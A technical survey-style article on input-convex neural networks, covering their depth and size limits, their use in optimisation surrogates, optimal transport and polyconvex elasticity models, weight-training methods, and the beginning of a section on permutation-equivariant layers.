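For example, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a negative output weight but is convex, because its slope increases from 1 to 2 at x = 0, where both units bend. Substituting ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x gives ReLU(x) + x, which is an ICNN with one hidden unit and a direct connection from input to output.

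In the same way, units that bend in the same place can be merged into one unit plus a linear function. Each remaining unit then bends the function along its own line (a plane or hyperplane with more than two inputs). Near a point on that line where no other unit bends, the sign of the unit's output weight decides whether the function bends upwards or downwards. A convex function never bends downwards, so every output weight must be non-negative, and the merged network is an ICNN with no more units than before.

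If an unconstrained ReLU network with one hidden layer comes within less than 1/12 of the maximum of three numbers at all seven points above, it can't be convex, since otherwise an ICNN would match it. Its accuracy depends on small violations of convexity, even though the maximum is convex.

### A convex network that isn't an ICNN

With two hidden layers, the constraint can exclude convex functions that an unconstrained network of the same shape computes. The small network of Gagneux and colleagues with a weight of −1 between its hidden layers is such a case. Its first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x₁) and u₂ = ReLU(x₂). The second computes

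p = ReLU(−u₁ + u₂ − 1) and q = ReLU(2u₁ + u₂ − 0.5),

and the output is p + q. The table shows the effect of increasing x₁ while x₂ stays at 2.

| x₁ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The unit p is not convex, because it stays constant and then decreases. The output rises by 0, then 1, then 2 per step, which is consistent with convexity.

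The same thing happens at every other input. Where p is on, u₂ exceeds 1 + u₁, so q is also on and outweighs p. The function therefore never bends downwards where u₁ switches on. The other bends also go upwards, because u₂ has only positive weights and p and q enter the output with positive weights. Checking these bends is enough, because Gagneux and colleagues prove that a piecewise linear function is convex exactly when it bends upwards across every boundary between neighbouring flat pieces.

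No ICNN of the same shape can compute this function. Bakaev and colleagues cite a stronger form of this result, that no ICNN with two hidden layers can compute the function at any width.

A third hidden layer is enough. Let h = ReLU(u₁ + 0.5u₂ − 0.25), which is half of q. Then the output equals

h + 1.5x₂ − 1.25 + ReLU(h − 1.5x₂ + 1.25).

At (2, 2), for instance, h is 2.75 and the last ReLU returns 1, so the total is 2.75 + 3 − 1.25 + 1 = 5.5, as in the table. The weights on hidden units are all positive, and the only negative weight acts on x₂. The network has hidden layers of 2, 1 and 2 units, where one unit in the last layer passes h on to the output. For this function, one extra hidden layer and one extra unit are enough to satisfy the constraint.

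### The maximum of n numbers

For other functions, the extra depth grows without limit. Bakaev and colleagues prove that an ICNN needs n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers, however wide the layers are, so the chain above has the smallest possible depth.

The proof turns functions into geometric shapes. A convex piecewise linear function that scales with its input is the maximum of several linear functions. The slopes of each linear function are the coordinates of a point, and the shape with these points as its corners determines the function. For max(x₁, x₂, x₃), the shape is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For the maximum of four numbers, the shape is a triangular pyramid, and the pattern continues in higher dimensions.

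An ICNN builds such shapes from single points with two operations. Adding two functions adds every point of one shape to every point of the other. Applying a ReLU adds the origin as a new point and fills in the space between it and the old shape. The direct connections can shift the shape before and after the ReLU, so an ICNN can add any single point, not just the origin.

Two segments that point in different directions add up to a parallelogram. The only shapes that add up to a triangle are scaled copies of that triangle and single points, and the same is true of the pyramid and its higher-dimensional versions. So if a sum produces one of these shapes, at least one of the shapes being added was already a scaled copy of it, and the network must have completed that copy earlier with a ReLU that added the last corner.

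Before that ReLU, the shape already contained the face opposite the new corner, which is the shape for the maximum of the other n − 1 numbers. Bakaev and colleagues restrict the whole network to this face and obtain an ICNN for the maximum of n − 1 numbers with one fewer hidden layer. They repeat this step until one number remains, which needs no hidden layer, so the original network must have had at least n − 1 hidden layers.

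An unconstrained network can instead find the maximum of each pair of numbers, then the maximum of each pair of results, and so on. This takes 10 hidden layers for 1,000 numbers, while an ICNN needs 999. The network computes each maximum as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). From the second round on, both a and b are computed from hidden units, so subtracting b needs a negative weight on a hidden unit. An ICNN can subtract only linear functions of the original input, so it can't compare two earlier maxima this way.

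Bakaev and colleagues note that the necessary depth depends on the type of unit. If each unit returns the larger of two weighted sums, the tournament needs no subtraction, and ideas from a 2024 paper by Juan Valerdi imply that the necessary depth grows only logarithmically with n.

### Three inputs and unlimited depth

The maximum of n numbers forces more depth only as n grows, but Bakaev and colleagues also show that three inputs are enough to force any depth. For every k, they construct a convex function of three inputs that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and on the order of k² units can compute, but no ICNN with k hidden layers can. Valerdi had proved a similar result for four inputs, using the stronger units that return the larger of two sums, and had left the case of three inputs open.

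The shape for this function is a solid whose surface includes a large patch of triangles. Bakaev and colleagues build the patch from the flat grid of equilateral triangles, in which six triangles meet at every corner. They take all grid points within r steps of a centre, which gives 1 + 3r(r + 1) points, or 331 for r = 10. They then project these points onto a sphere, where they become corners of the solid.

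The proof then works backwards from the output of an ICNN for this function. If the solid is a sum of other shapes, at least one of them contains a scaled copy of the entire connected patch, so undoing a sum does not break up the patch. Undoing a ReLU removes one corner and damages only the triangles around it. The network starts from single points, which have no triangles, so the ReLUs have to break up the whole patch.

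Bakaev and colleagues turn this into a one-player game. Each move picks a grid point and deletes it along with its neighbours, at most seven points. If this splits the patch, the player continues on all the pieces at once, and only the piece that takes the most moves counts towards the total. This matches the network, where units in the same layer can work on separate pieces.

At some point, the player must cut off a piece that contains a fixed share of the points. In a flat grid, the boundary of such a piece has length at least proportional to r, just as a country with a large area can't have a very short border. The player must delete every point on this boundary and can delete at most seven per move, so the number of moves is also at least proportional to r. The solid has about 3r² corners, so the required depth grows at least like the square root of the number of corners. The chain computes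 the same function with fewer hidden layers than there are corners, so the minimum depth lies between these two bounds.

With two inputs, this obstacle disappears for functions that scale with their input. Bakaev and colleagues prove that every polygon is a sum of segments and triangles. An ICNN can build a segment with one hidden layer and a triangle with two, so two hidden layers are always enough. The example of Gagneux and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because its biases keep the function from scaling with its input.

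### Two hidden layers without the constraint

Unconstrained networks never need more than two hidden layers to compute a piecewise linear function, according to proofs from October 2026. Researchers had known since 2018 that the tournament can compute any piecewise linear function of n inputs with about log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. A 2023 paper conjectured that this depth was necessary. Bakaev and co-workers disproved the conjecture with a network that finds the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers instead of three, and a computer-assisted construction extended this to twelve numbers. *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough to find the maximum of any number of inputs.

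Solving the problem for the maximum is enough, because every piecewise linear function of n inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maximums of n + 1 affine functions. Brunck and colleagues build the shape that corresponds to the maximum from pyramids whose bases are parallelograms or their higher-dimensional versions. Each base is a sum of segments, which takes one hidden layer, and adding the tip takes a second.

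To combine the pyramids, they rely on a rule for shapes that overlap. If two shapes A and B together form a convex shape, the function for the combined shape is the function for A plus the function for B minus the function for their overlap. For instance, the interval from 0 to 2 consists of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which share the point 1. The corresponding functions satisfy

max(0, 2t) = max(0, t) + max(t, 2t) − t.

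In this small case the subtracted function is linear, so an ICNN could subtract it too. In higher dimensions the overlap usually has several corners, so subtracting its function requires a negative weight on hidden units.

One of the paper's two proofs adds and subtracts a large family of pyramids so that, after dividing by n!, only the shape for the maximum and some flatter shapes remain. The flatter shapes correspond to maximums of fewer numbers, which, by induction, the network can already compute.

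Each pyramid's function is itself an ICNN with two hidden layers, because it is the maximum of a linear function and a sum of simpler maximums. The negative weights can therefore all be in the output layer, so every piecewise linear function, convex or not, is the difference of two ICNNs with two hidden layers. If the output weights also have to be non-negative, there is no limit on how many hidden layers a convex function of three inputs can need. But allowing the subtraction would remove the guarantee of convexity by construction, because the difference of two convex functions need not be convex.

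The two-layer networks can be very large. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplifies the construction and gives an explicit formula for the number of units. The table compares Zimmermann's networks with the tournament and the ICNN chain for computing the maximum of n numbers.

| Numbers to compare | ICNN chain: hidden layers | ICNN chain: hidden units | Tournament: hidden layers | Zimmermann's network: hidden units in two layers |
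|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 325 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 9,718 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 4 | about 1.25 trillion |

The last column is an upper bound from one construction, and smaller networks may exist. For four numbers, the tournament already has two hidden layers and needs only a few units. Still, the comparison shows that the ICNN's disadvantage for the maximum is only in depth. If a small error is acceptable, an unconstrained network with two hidden layers can approximate the maximum of n numbers with a number of units proportional to n², according to a 2024 result cited by Bakaev and colleagues.

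The exact two-layer networks also depend on fractional weights. Brunck and colleagues recall that networks with whole-number weights need the tournament's depth to compute the maximum. With fractional weights, the number of binary digits the weights need grows at least roughly like the square root of n.

These results appear in preprints. Brunck and colleagues used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of their two proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They checked by hand that the definitions and the statement were as intended, and they acknowledge that AI models contributed substantially to the mathematics. Zimmermann found his proof with AI tools that search for proofs in Lean, and he names the work of Brunck and colleagues as its inspiration. Tallavarjula and Rastegar have a third proof.

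The 2018 result already shows that two hidden layers are enough for an unconstrained network with three inputs, so the function built from the patch of triangles separates ICNNs from unconstrained networks even without these preprints.

### Exponential size

The ICNNs discussed so far need many layers but few units. Hertrich and Loho (2024) prove in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* that for some functions, ICNNs of any depth need exponentially many units.

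One of their examples is maximum-weight matching. Given a graph with a weight on each edge, the task is to choose edges that share no endpoints and have the largest possible total weight. An example is pairing up workers when some pairs work better together than others. Each matching's total is a linear function of the weights, so the best total is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. There are 654,729,075 ways to divide 20 people into pairs, but an algorithm that Jack Edmonds published in 1965 finds the best matching in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

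The lower bound relies on converting an ICNN into a linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The conversion replaces each unit z = ReLU(s) with the two inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, then minimises the output. Raising z can never lower the output, because all the weights on hidden units are non-negative. The smallest output therefore occurs when every z equals the larger of 0 and s, which is the value the network computes. A negative weight would break this conversion, because the program could then lower the output by making some z larger than the unit's true value.

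An ICNN thus gives a linear program with about twice as many inequalities as the network has units. By a standard duality argument, the program yields a description of the matchings with about as many inequalities. Thomas Rothvoß proved that every such description of the matchings in a complete graph needs exponentially many inequalities, so the ICNN needs exponentially many units. Hertrich and Loho extend the bound to networks that only approximate the function.

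The size bound applies to networks whose units return the larger of two weighted sums. ReLU units are a special case, so the bound also covers ReLU networks, and the stronger units that make the tournament possible don't avoid the exponential size. With these stronger units, allowing negative weights on the inputs doesn't make an ICNN for a monotone function any smaller than a network with only non-negative weights. With ReLU units, an ICNN needs negative input weights to compute, or even approximate, the maximum of two numbers.

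Hertrich and Loho could not prove a similar bound for unconstrained networks. They can write an unconstrained network as the difference of two linear programs by collecting positive and negative terms separately, but nobody has found a useful lower bound on the size of such a pair. It is therefore unknown whether a small unconstrained network can compute maximum-weight matching, and how much of the exponential size is due to the convexity constraint.

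## Input-convex networks in optimisation, transport and material models

These lower bounds matter little if a small ICNN fits the data well enough. People accept the constraint when a later calculation depends on convexity, most directly in optimisation, where the network's output is the quantity to minimise.

### Standing in for a costly model

Suppose a company wants the cheapest settings for a plant, and its only model is a simulator that needs several minutes per run. The company can run the simulator a few thousand times, train a network (called a surrogate) on the results, and let an optimiser search the network instead. If the surrogate is an ICNN and the task is to minimise its output over a range of allowed settings, the optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point, as it can with an unconstrained network.

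A solver can still minimise an unconstrained ReLU network exactly, but it needs a binary variable for each unit to record whether the unit is on. The branch and bound method first lets these variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program and gives a lower bound on the minimum. It then fixes the variables one by one and discards every case whose bound is worse than a solution it already has. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each unit.

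Minimising an ICNN's output requires no binary variables. The linear program behind the matching bound, which has two inequalities for each unit, also works here with the input as a variable, so solving it once finds the input that gives the lowest output.

Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, prove that the yes-or-no formulation shares this advantage, because for an ICNN, allowing fractional values doesn't change the minimum. They fitted x² between −2 and 2 with an ordinary network and an ICNN, each with two hidden layers of four units. With fractional values allowed, the linear program for the ordinary network returned values well below the network's output, while the one for the ICNN returned exactly the network's output at every point they checked.

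### When nothing pushes the output down

The inequalities only ensure that the reported output y is at least the network's true output. If the problem doesn't reward a low y, the solver can return a y that is too high. Suppose a wine producer uses an ICNN to predict quality and wants the cheapest blend with a predicted quality of at least 6. The linear program can then return a cheap blend with a predicted quality of 4 and y = 6, because 6 ≥ 4 satisfies the inequality.

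This problem does not arise if quality is a concave function of the ingredients, because its negative is then convex. The producer can train the ICNN on the negated quality, and the same inequalities keep the reported quality at or below the prediction.

A convex quality score can cause difficulty even outside the linear program. The inputs where a convex function exceeds a limit may not form a convex set, unlike those where it stays below the limit. For example, x² ≥ 1 leaves two separate pieces, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1. Each piece has its own minimum of the objective, so false local minima can return even though the network is convex.

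Liu and colleagues handle such cases by adding an upper bound on y. With one input, the bound is the straight line between the network's values at the two ends of the interval. For a box of n inputs, it uses the network's values at all 2ⁿ corners. They prove that the lower and upper bounds together describe the smallest convex set that contains the network's graph, so no convex relaxation of the network can be tighter.

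Their algorithm first solves the linear program without the upper bound and compares the program's output with the network's true output at the chosen input. If the two differ by more than 1%, it halves the box along its widest side, adds the upper bound in each half and repeats. For x² between −2 and 2, the upper bound is the constant 4, which is 4 too high at x = 0, but between 0 and 2 it is 2x, which is never more than 1 too high. The algorithm branches on inputs instead of units, so a larger network doesn't multiply the cases, but each additional input doubles the number of corners of the box.

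### Solving times and accuracy

Liu and colleagues compared ICNNs with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and width on three published problems. The table gives times in seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi, with a one-hour limit.

| Problem | Ordinary network, yes-or-no variables | ICNN, yes-or-no variables | ICNN, branching on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid, two hidden layers of 50 units | 54 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
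| Food aid, three hidden layers of 100 units | over an hour | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Oil routing, 8 wells | 352 | 34 | 241 |
| Oil routing, 12 wells | over an hour | 288 | over an hour |
| Wine, 4 blends | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wine, 5 blends | 26 | 204 | over an hour |

The food aid problem is to choose amounts of 25 foods and their shipping routes at the lowest cost, with a network predicting how palatable the food is. Palatability is roughly concave and has to exceed a minimum, so the linear program was exact for every network size. This avoided the need for the upper bound, which would have required 2²⁵ corners, about 34 million.

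The ICNN's speed advantage matters less because its validation error was 19% to 42% higher than the ordinary network's at four of the six network sizes, though lower at the other two. The smallest ordinary network, with two hidden layers of ten units, had a slightly lower error than any of the six ICNNs, and Gurobi solved it in 0.28 seconds. The ICNN's advantage is therefore over the larger ordinary networks, some of which were more accurate but could not be solved within an hour.

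In the oil problem, the solver connects wells to pipelines to maximise production. One surrogate per well predicts the flow from the pressure, and another predicts the pressure drop in the riser, the pipe that carries the oil up to the processing plant. The ICNNs and the ordinary networks were about equally accurate for the wells, but the ICNN's mean squared error for the riser was nine times that of the ordinary network. Liu and colleagues still consider this error acceptable relative to the size of the pressures. For eight wells, the ICNNs' best plan had a predicted output 5.7% lower than the ordinary networks' best plan. Both outputs are surrogate predictions, so the comparison doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

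The choice of solver also matters. With the free solver HiGHS, branching on inputs took 339 seconds for eight wells and the yes-or-no formulation of the ICNN took 1,338. HiGHS found no feasible plan for the ordinary networks within an hour.

In the wine problem, the networks predict quality from 11 chemical and physical measurements. The ICNN and the ordinary network had similar validation errors, 0.445 and 0.434. But with five blends, Gurobi solved the ordinary network about eight times faster. Both formulations started from the same lower bound on the cost, but the ordinary network allowed a cheaper blend, so its best solution was closer to that bound. Branching on inputs failed because the 11 inputs for each blend give 2¹¹ = 2,048 corners, and the algorithm must handle all of them at every step.

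### A relation that isn't convex

If the true relation isn't convex, an ICNN removes the false minima by fitting a different function. For example, (x² − 1)² on the interval from −√2 to √2 is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, and rises to 1 at x = 0 and at both ends. By the argument that ruled out the square root for non-negative ReLU networks, every convex function differs from this one by at least 1/2 somewhere, and the constant 1/2 achieves that error. An optimiser may correctly return x = 0 as a minimum of that constant, although the true function is at its maximum there.

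Liu and colleagues recommend training a small ordinary network and two small ICNNs, one on the data and one on the negated data, before training the final surrogate. If either ICNN comes close to the ordinary network's validation error, the relation is roughly convex or concave, and the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly. They call this check ad hoc and would like to replace it with a more rigorous one, such as a test based on the convexity conditions of Gagneux and colleagues.

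### The cheapest way to move a distribution

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one probability distribution into another while moving the mass as little as possible, measured here by average squared distance. Yann Brenier's theorem connects this problem to ICNNs. If the first distribution has a density, so that no single point holds a positive share of the mass, the optimal map is the gradient of a convex function.

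To see why, suppose the cheapest map T sends x to T(x) and y to T(y). Swapping the two destinations can't reduce the cost, so

|x − T(x)|² + |y − T(y)|² ≤ |x − T(y)|² + |y − T(x)|².

Expanding the squares and cancelling equal terms leaves

(x − y)·(T(x) − T(y)) ≥ 0.

In one dimension this means T never decreases, so grains never overtake each other. Moving grains from 0 and 1 to 2 and 3 gives a total squared distance of 4 + 4 = 8 if they keep their order and 9 + 1 = 10 if they swap. A function that never decreases is the slope of a convex function. In higher dimensions, the total must also not fall when grains exchange destinations in a longer cycle, where x takes y's destination, y takes that of a third point, and so on. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar proved that the maps satisfying this condition for cycles of every length are the gradients of convex functions.

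Conversely, the gradient of any convex function is the optimal transport map from the source distribution to whatever distribution it produces. An ICNN's gradient is therefore an optimal map throughout training, including at initialisation. Training still has to make the distribution it produces match the target, and this is not guaranteed.

One way to train the ICNN f is to minimise the sum of two averages. The first is the average of f(x) over the source, and the second is the average over the target of the conjugate

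f*(y) = max over x of (x·y − f(x)).

Computing the conjugate requires searching for the best x at every target point. Because f is convex, the function being maximised is concave, so any local maximum is also global. To avoid repeating the search, some methods train a second ICNN whose gradient predicts the best x.

The activation must be smooth here, because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each of its linear pieces and would map every piece of the source to a single point. A common smooth replacement is the softplus, log(1 + e^z), which is also convex and increasing.

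Convex potential flows instead train the gradient map by maximising the likelihood of the data. As Siahkoohi (2026) explains in *A Lift for Input-Convex Neural Net Training*, these flows use a strongly convex ICNN, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Its gradient therefore has an inverse, so the model can compute the exact density at any point.

In principle, the conjugate method doesn't need the convexity constraint. Replacing any f with the largest convex function below it leaves the conjugate unchanged and never raises the first average, so training already favours convex functions. An unconstrained network can therefore approach the right answer, but until then its gradient may send grains past each other, and the search for the conjugate may stop at a local maximum that is not the global one.

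In 2021, Alexander Korotin and co-workers used the converse of Brenier's theorem to build a benchmark for optimal transport solvers. They generated pairs of distributions from the gradients of ICNNs, so the optimal transport map between each pair was known exactly. Many solvers that did well in applications recovered these maps poorly. A solver with unconstrained networks was among the most accurate, so ICNNs had no clear advantage even though the correct maps came from ICNNs.

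### One energy function for an elastic material

Engineers describe an elastic material by the energy it stores per unit volume when deformed. A 3 × 3 matrix F represents the deformation near a point, and the derivatives of the energy with respect to F give the stresses. Rotating the whole body must not change the energy, and engineers want it to be convex in some sense so that a state of lowest energy exists.

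Plain convexity in F conflicts with rotation invariance. For an undeformed body, F is the identity and the energy is zero. Rotating the body by 180 degrees about a vertical axis gives F = diag(−1, −1, 1), and the energy is still zero. The midpoint of these two matrices is diag(0, 0, 1), which describes a body squashed onto a vertical line. If the energy were convex in F, squashing the body this way would take no energy.

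John Ball's solution, from the 1970s, is polyconvexity, which requires the energy to be a convex function of F, its cofactors and its determinant taken together. The cofactors describe how areas change and the determinant how volumes change. In the example, the resting and rotated bodies both have determinant 1, so the midpoint of their combined lists of F, cofactors and determinant also has determinant 1. The squashed body has determinant 0, so it isn't at that midpoint and the inequality no longer applies to it. Under suitable growth conditions, polyconvexity ensures that a deformed body has a state of lowest energy.

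*Mixture of Polyconvex Neural Potentials for Parametric Hyperelasticity* builds such an energy for rubber-like materials. Rotation drops out first, because the energy depends on F only through C = FᵀF, and a rotation R leaves C unchanged since (RF)ᵀ(RF) = FᵀRᵀRF = FᵀF. For a material that behaves the same in all directions and keeps its volume, two numbers are then enough:

- I₁, the sum of the squares of the entries of F
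- I₂, the sum of the squares of its cofactors

I₁ and I₂ both equal 3 at rest and are larger in every other state. The network's inputs are ξ₁ = I₁ − 3 and ξ₂ = I₂^(3/2) − 3√3. If the material can change volume, I₁ and I₂ are first rescaled to remove that change, and the power 3/2 is then necessary because the rescaled I₂ isn't polyconvex by itself. Stretching a rubber band to twice its length gives I₁ = 5 and I₂ = 4.25, so the inputs are 2 and about 3.57, whatever the band's orientation.

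The network then has to be non-decreasing as well as convex in these inputs, because convexity alone doesn't guarantee polyconvexity. For example, −ξ₁ is linear and therefore convex in ξ₁, but as a function of F it is 3 minus a sum of squares, which isn't polyconvex. The weights on the inputs therefore have to be non-negative too. The resulting energy is lowest at rest.

Some polyconvex energies don't fit this recipe. One example is the energy √I₁ − √3 for an incompressible material. I₁ is the sum of the squared entries of F, so √I₁ is the length of the vector of those entries. Length is a convex function, so the energy is polyconvex. But the energy is concave in I₁. For example, √I₁ is 2 at I₁ = 4, above the 1.98 on the straight line between its values at 3 and 5. A network that is convex in I₁ therefore can't represent this energy exactly. Convexity in the chosen inputs is sufficient for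 polyconvexity but not necessary.

The design extends to families of materials, such as printed polymers with different compositions. An unconstrained network takes the composition as input and outputs non-negative multipliers for a few shared energy functions. The weighted sum of these functions is still polyconvex. On data from 3D-printed polymers and on synthetic data, this mixture made better predictions for unseen compositions than a single network that received the composition at every layer. Both models are guaranteed to be polyconvex, so the comparison doesn't measure how requiring polyconvexity affects accuracy.

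### What sign restrictions miss at small strains

For small deformations, such as those in a loaded steel beam, the energy depends on the strain ε, the symmetric part of the matrix of displacement slopes. Small rotations affect only the antisymmetric part.

Gammer studies symmetric polyconvexity, the version of polyconvexity for this setting. In two dimensions, the energy must be a convex function of ε and det ε that is non-increasing in det ε. The second condition comes from rotations, which the antisymmetric part of the displacement matrix A describes. If that part has entries ω and −ω, then det A = det ε + ω². So −det ε = ω² − det A, which is convex in A and det A together, whereas det ε isn't. In three dimensions, the cofactor matrix of ε replaces the determinant.

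A natural design is an ICNN with sign restrictions on the weights that act on the cofactors. Gammer proves that with ReLU this design can't approximate all the energies it should. His example is

max(−2p − q, −p − 2q),

where p and q are two entries of the cofactor matrix. It is 0 at (0, 0), −1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −3 at (1, 1). The four-corner argument about the maximum of two numbers applies here too. A sign-restricted ReLU network's outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must add up to at least as much as those at the other two corners, but here the sums are −3 and −2, so the network is wrong by at least 1/4 at some corner. Gammer also shows that no rewriting of the energy as another convex function of ε and its cofactors avoids the problem.

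His fix replaces each ReLU with the larger of two weighted sums. These networks can approximate every symmetric polyconvex energy as closely as desired on a bounded set of strains, including energies of materials that behave differently in different directions. The proof again compares tangent planes one after another. The planes' slopes always satisfy the sign restriction, but with ReLU each comparison would need the difference of two planes, whose slopes can violate it.

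Deep chains aren't always necessary, because one hidden layer with 40 weighted sums in 20 pairs can produce 910,596 flat pieces. In two dimensions the sign-restricted ReLU design still works, because the planes can be sorted by their single slope in det ε. Gammer warns that this ordering may cause problems in training.

The universality result covers only polyconvex energies, and some materials have energies that are not polyconvex. Certain alloys lower their energy by splitting into fine layers of two phases, which a polyconvex energy can't represent. For these, Gammer trains the network to approximate the largest symmetric polyconvex function below the true energy. An accurate fit gives a lower bound on the effective energy of the layered material. The architecture guarantees that the output is polyconvex, but numerical checks are needed to see how close it is to the best lower bound.

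### Weights that should be zero

All three applications require training weights that can't become negative, and the best value for many of these weights is at or near zero. Liu and colleagues set negative weights to zero, a method called clipping or projection. Their ICNNs for the food aid problem took 18% to 49% longer to train than the ordinary networks.

With projection, the set of weights at zero tends to keep changing. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data, and an unusual batch can push a weight up from zero even if the average gradient pushes it down. This noise doesn't fade as training converges. In a simplified model, Siahkoohi calculates that if the average downward push equals the standard deviation of the noise, a weight at zero leaves after about 6.3 steps on average, whatever the step size, and then drifts back. A smaller step size only reduces how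 far the weight strays.

The main alternative is a smooth reparameterisation, here setting each weight to the softplus of an unrestricted number u. The slope of the softplus is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which is about 0.05 at u = −2.94 and 0.0009 at u = −7. At u = −2.94, the gradient with respect to u is 5% of the gradient with respect to the weight, and a small change in u changes the weight by 5% of that amount. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the weight at 0.25% of the speed it would have if updated directly. Siahkoohi calls the region where the slope is 0.05 or less the shoulder.

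A weight on the shoulder can get stuck if it must pass through worse values to reach a better one. Only noise can move it past them, and the expected time this takes grows exponentially as the noise weakens. The softplus weakens the noise along with the gradient. Adam, the optimiser in all of Siahkoohi's experiments, partly offsets the slowdown by rescaling each weight's steps.

### The lift

Siahkoohi's method from May 2026, which he calls the lift, keeps the softplus but sets u = b + h(batch), where b is an ordinary trainable number and h is a hypernetwork that takes the current batch of data as input. The weight therefore varies from batch to batch, and this variation is correlated with the noise in the gradient because both come from the same data.

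Siahkoohi proves that this correlation adds a term to the noise in the updates. If the term is positive and stays positive after small corrections, a stuck weight escapes sooner, at least for small step sizes. The method doesn't ensure that the term is positive. After training, the hypernetwork takes one fixed set of data as input, and the result is an ordinary ICNN with constant positive weights, so the convexity proof still applies.

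The clearest gains came from energy-based models, in which an ICNN's output is the negative logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant. The density can therefore have only one peak or plateau. Siahkoohi fitted four known one-dimensional distributions with 30 training runs per method. The table shows the median total variation distance to the true distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

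| Distribution | Lift | Softplus | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.016 | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| Laplace | 0.027 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| Gamma | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Beta | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.072 |

The lift beat the softplus in all 120 paired runs. On three real datasets with 6, 21 and 43 variables, it also fitted better than both alternatives in every paired run that produced a valid result, though each dataset had only three runs. Surprisingly, on the one-dimensional problems the lift ended with more weights on the shoulder than the softplus did. A good fit needs most weights near zero, and the lift's advantage is that the other weights can move away from there. With the softplus, on every distribution except Beta, a weight that reached the shoulder almost never left.

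In an image task, the ICNN scores how unnatural a picture looks, and a solver uses the score to fill in missing pixels. The lift reached its best validation result in about a third of the training steps that the softplus needed. Both gave the same quality on test images, and both gave better pictures than projection. The step count leaves out the computation needed to run the hypernetwork in every step. The softplus could also reach its best validation result as early as the lift if the step size was four times the published one.

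The three methods gave similar results when few weights reached the shoulder. In one case, a transport map estimated the permeability of underground rock, described by 100 numbers, from 33 noisy pressure readings. No softplus weight reached the shoulder in any of ten runs, and the three methods predicted held-out data equally well. The lift also had no clear advantage over the softplus on held-out data for two-dimensional convex potential flows, where the published starting values keep nearly all weights off the shoulder.

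## Weight sharing for reordered inputs

Monotone and convex networks restrict the signs or sizes of their weights, while equivariant networks force some weights to be equal. The simplest case is an input list whose order has no meaning, such as the atoms of a molecule. A network that returns one number per atom should be equivariant under reordering of the list, and a network that returns one number for the whole molecule should be invariant.

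### The condition on one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, which has a row for each output and a column for each input. Suppose a symmetry multiplies the input by a matrix P and the output by a matrix Q. Equivariance then means that

W(Px) = Q(Wx) for every x.

Multiplying a matrix by an x with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column of the matrix, so two matrices that agree on every x are equal. The layer is therefore equivariant if and only if WP = QW for every transformation in the group. If the symmetry acts the same way on the input and the output, then Q = P, and W must commute with P. Navarro and Wilkinson (2026) mention the name "intertwiner" for such a matrix in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*. If the layer also adds biases b, setting x = 0 gives b = Qb, so the symmetry must leave the biases unchanged.

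A linear layer with two inputs and two outputs has a weight matrix W with rows (a, b) and (c, d). Swapping the inputs has the same effect as exchanging the columns of W, which gives the rows (b, a) and (d, c). Swapping the outputs has the same effect as exchanging the rows, which gives (c, d) and (a, b). The results agree only if a = d and b = c, leaving two free weights instead of four. With a = 3 and b = 1, the layer maps (2, 5) to (11, 17) and (5, 2) to (17, 11).

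### From n² weights to two

For reorderings, Yeh, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance Discovery by Learned Parameter-Sharing*, write the condition entry by entry. If π is a reordering that acts on inputs and outputs alike, then

W[i, j] = W[π(i), π(j)].

The weight connecting input j to output i must equal the weight at every position that a reordering in the group can move it to. These positions form an orbit, and the layer has one free weight per orbit.

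If the group contains all reorderings of n inputs, there are only two orbits. A position on the diagonal, which connects an input to its own output, can move to any other diagonal position but never off the diagonal. A position off the diagonal can move to any other such position, because some reordering takes i to any chosen k and j to any other chosen l. The matrix is therefore

W = λI + γ11ᵀ,

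where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. Output i is λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + … + xₙ). For 100 inputs, 10,000 weights shrink to two. *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) states this result as an if-and-only-if theorem, and *Deep Sets* (2017) made it the basis of a widely used family of networks.

*Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) gives another explanation of why the layer has two parameters. Every list of numbers is the sum of a constant part, which repeats the mean, and a part that adds up to zero. Reordering the list leaves the constant part unchanged and the other part still adds up to zero, and an equivariant matrix can only multiply each part by its own factor. For example, (1, 2, 6) is (3, 3, 3) plus (−2, −1, 3). With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the layer multiplies the constant part by λ + 3γ = 5 and the other part by λ = 2, which gives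 (15, 15, 15) + (−4, −2, 6) = (11, 13, 21).

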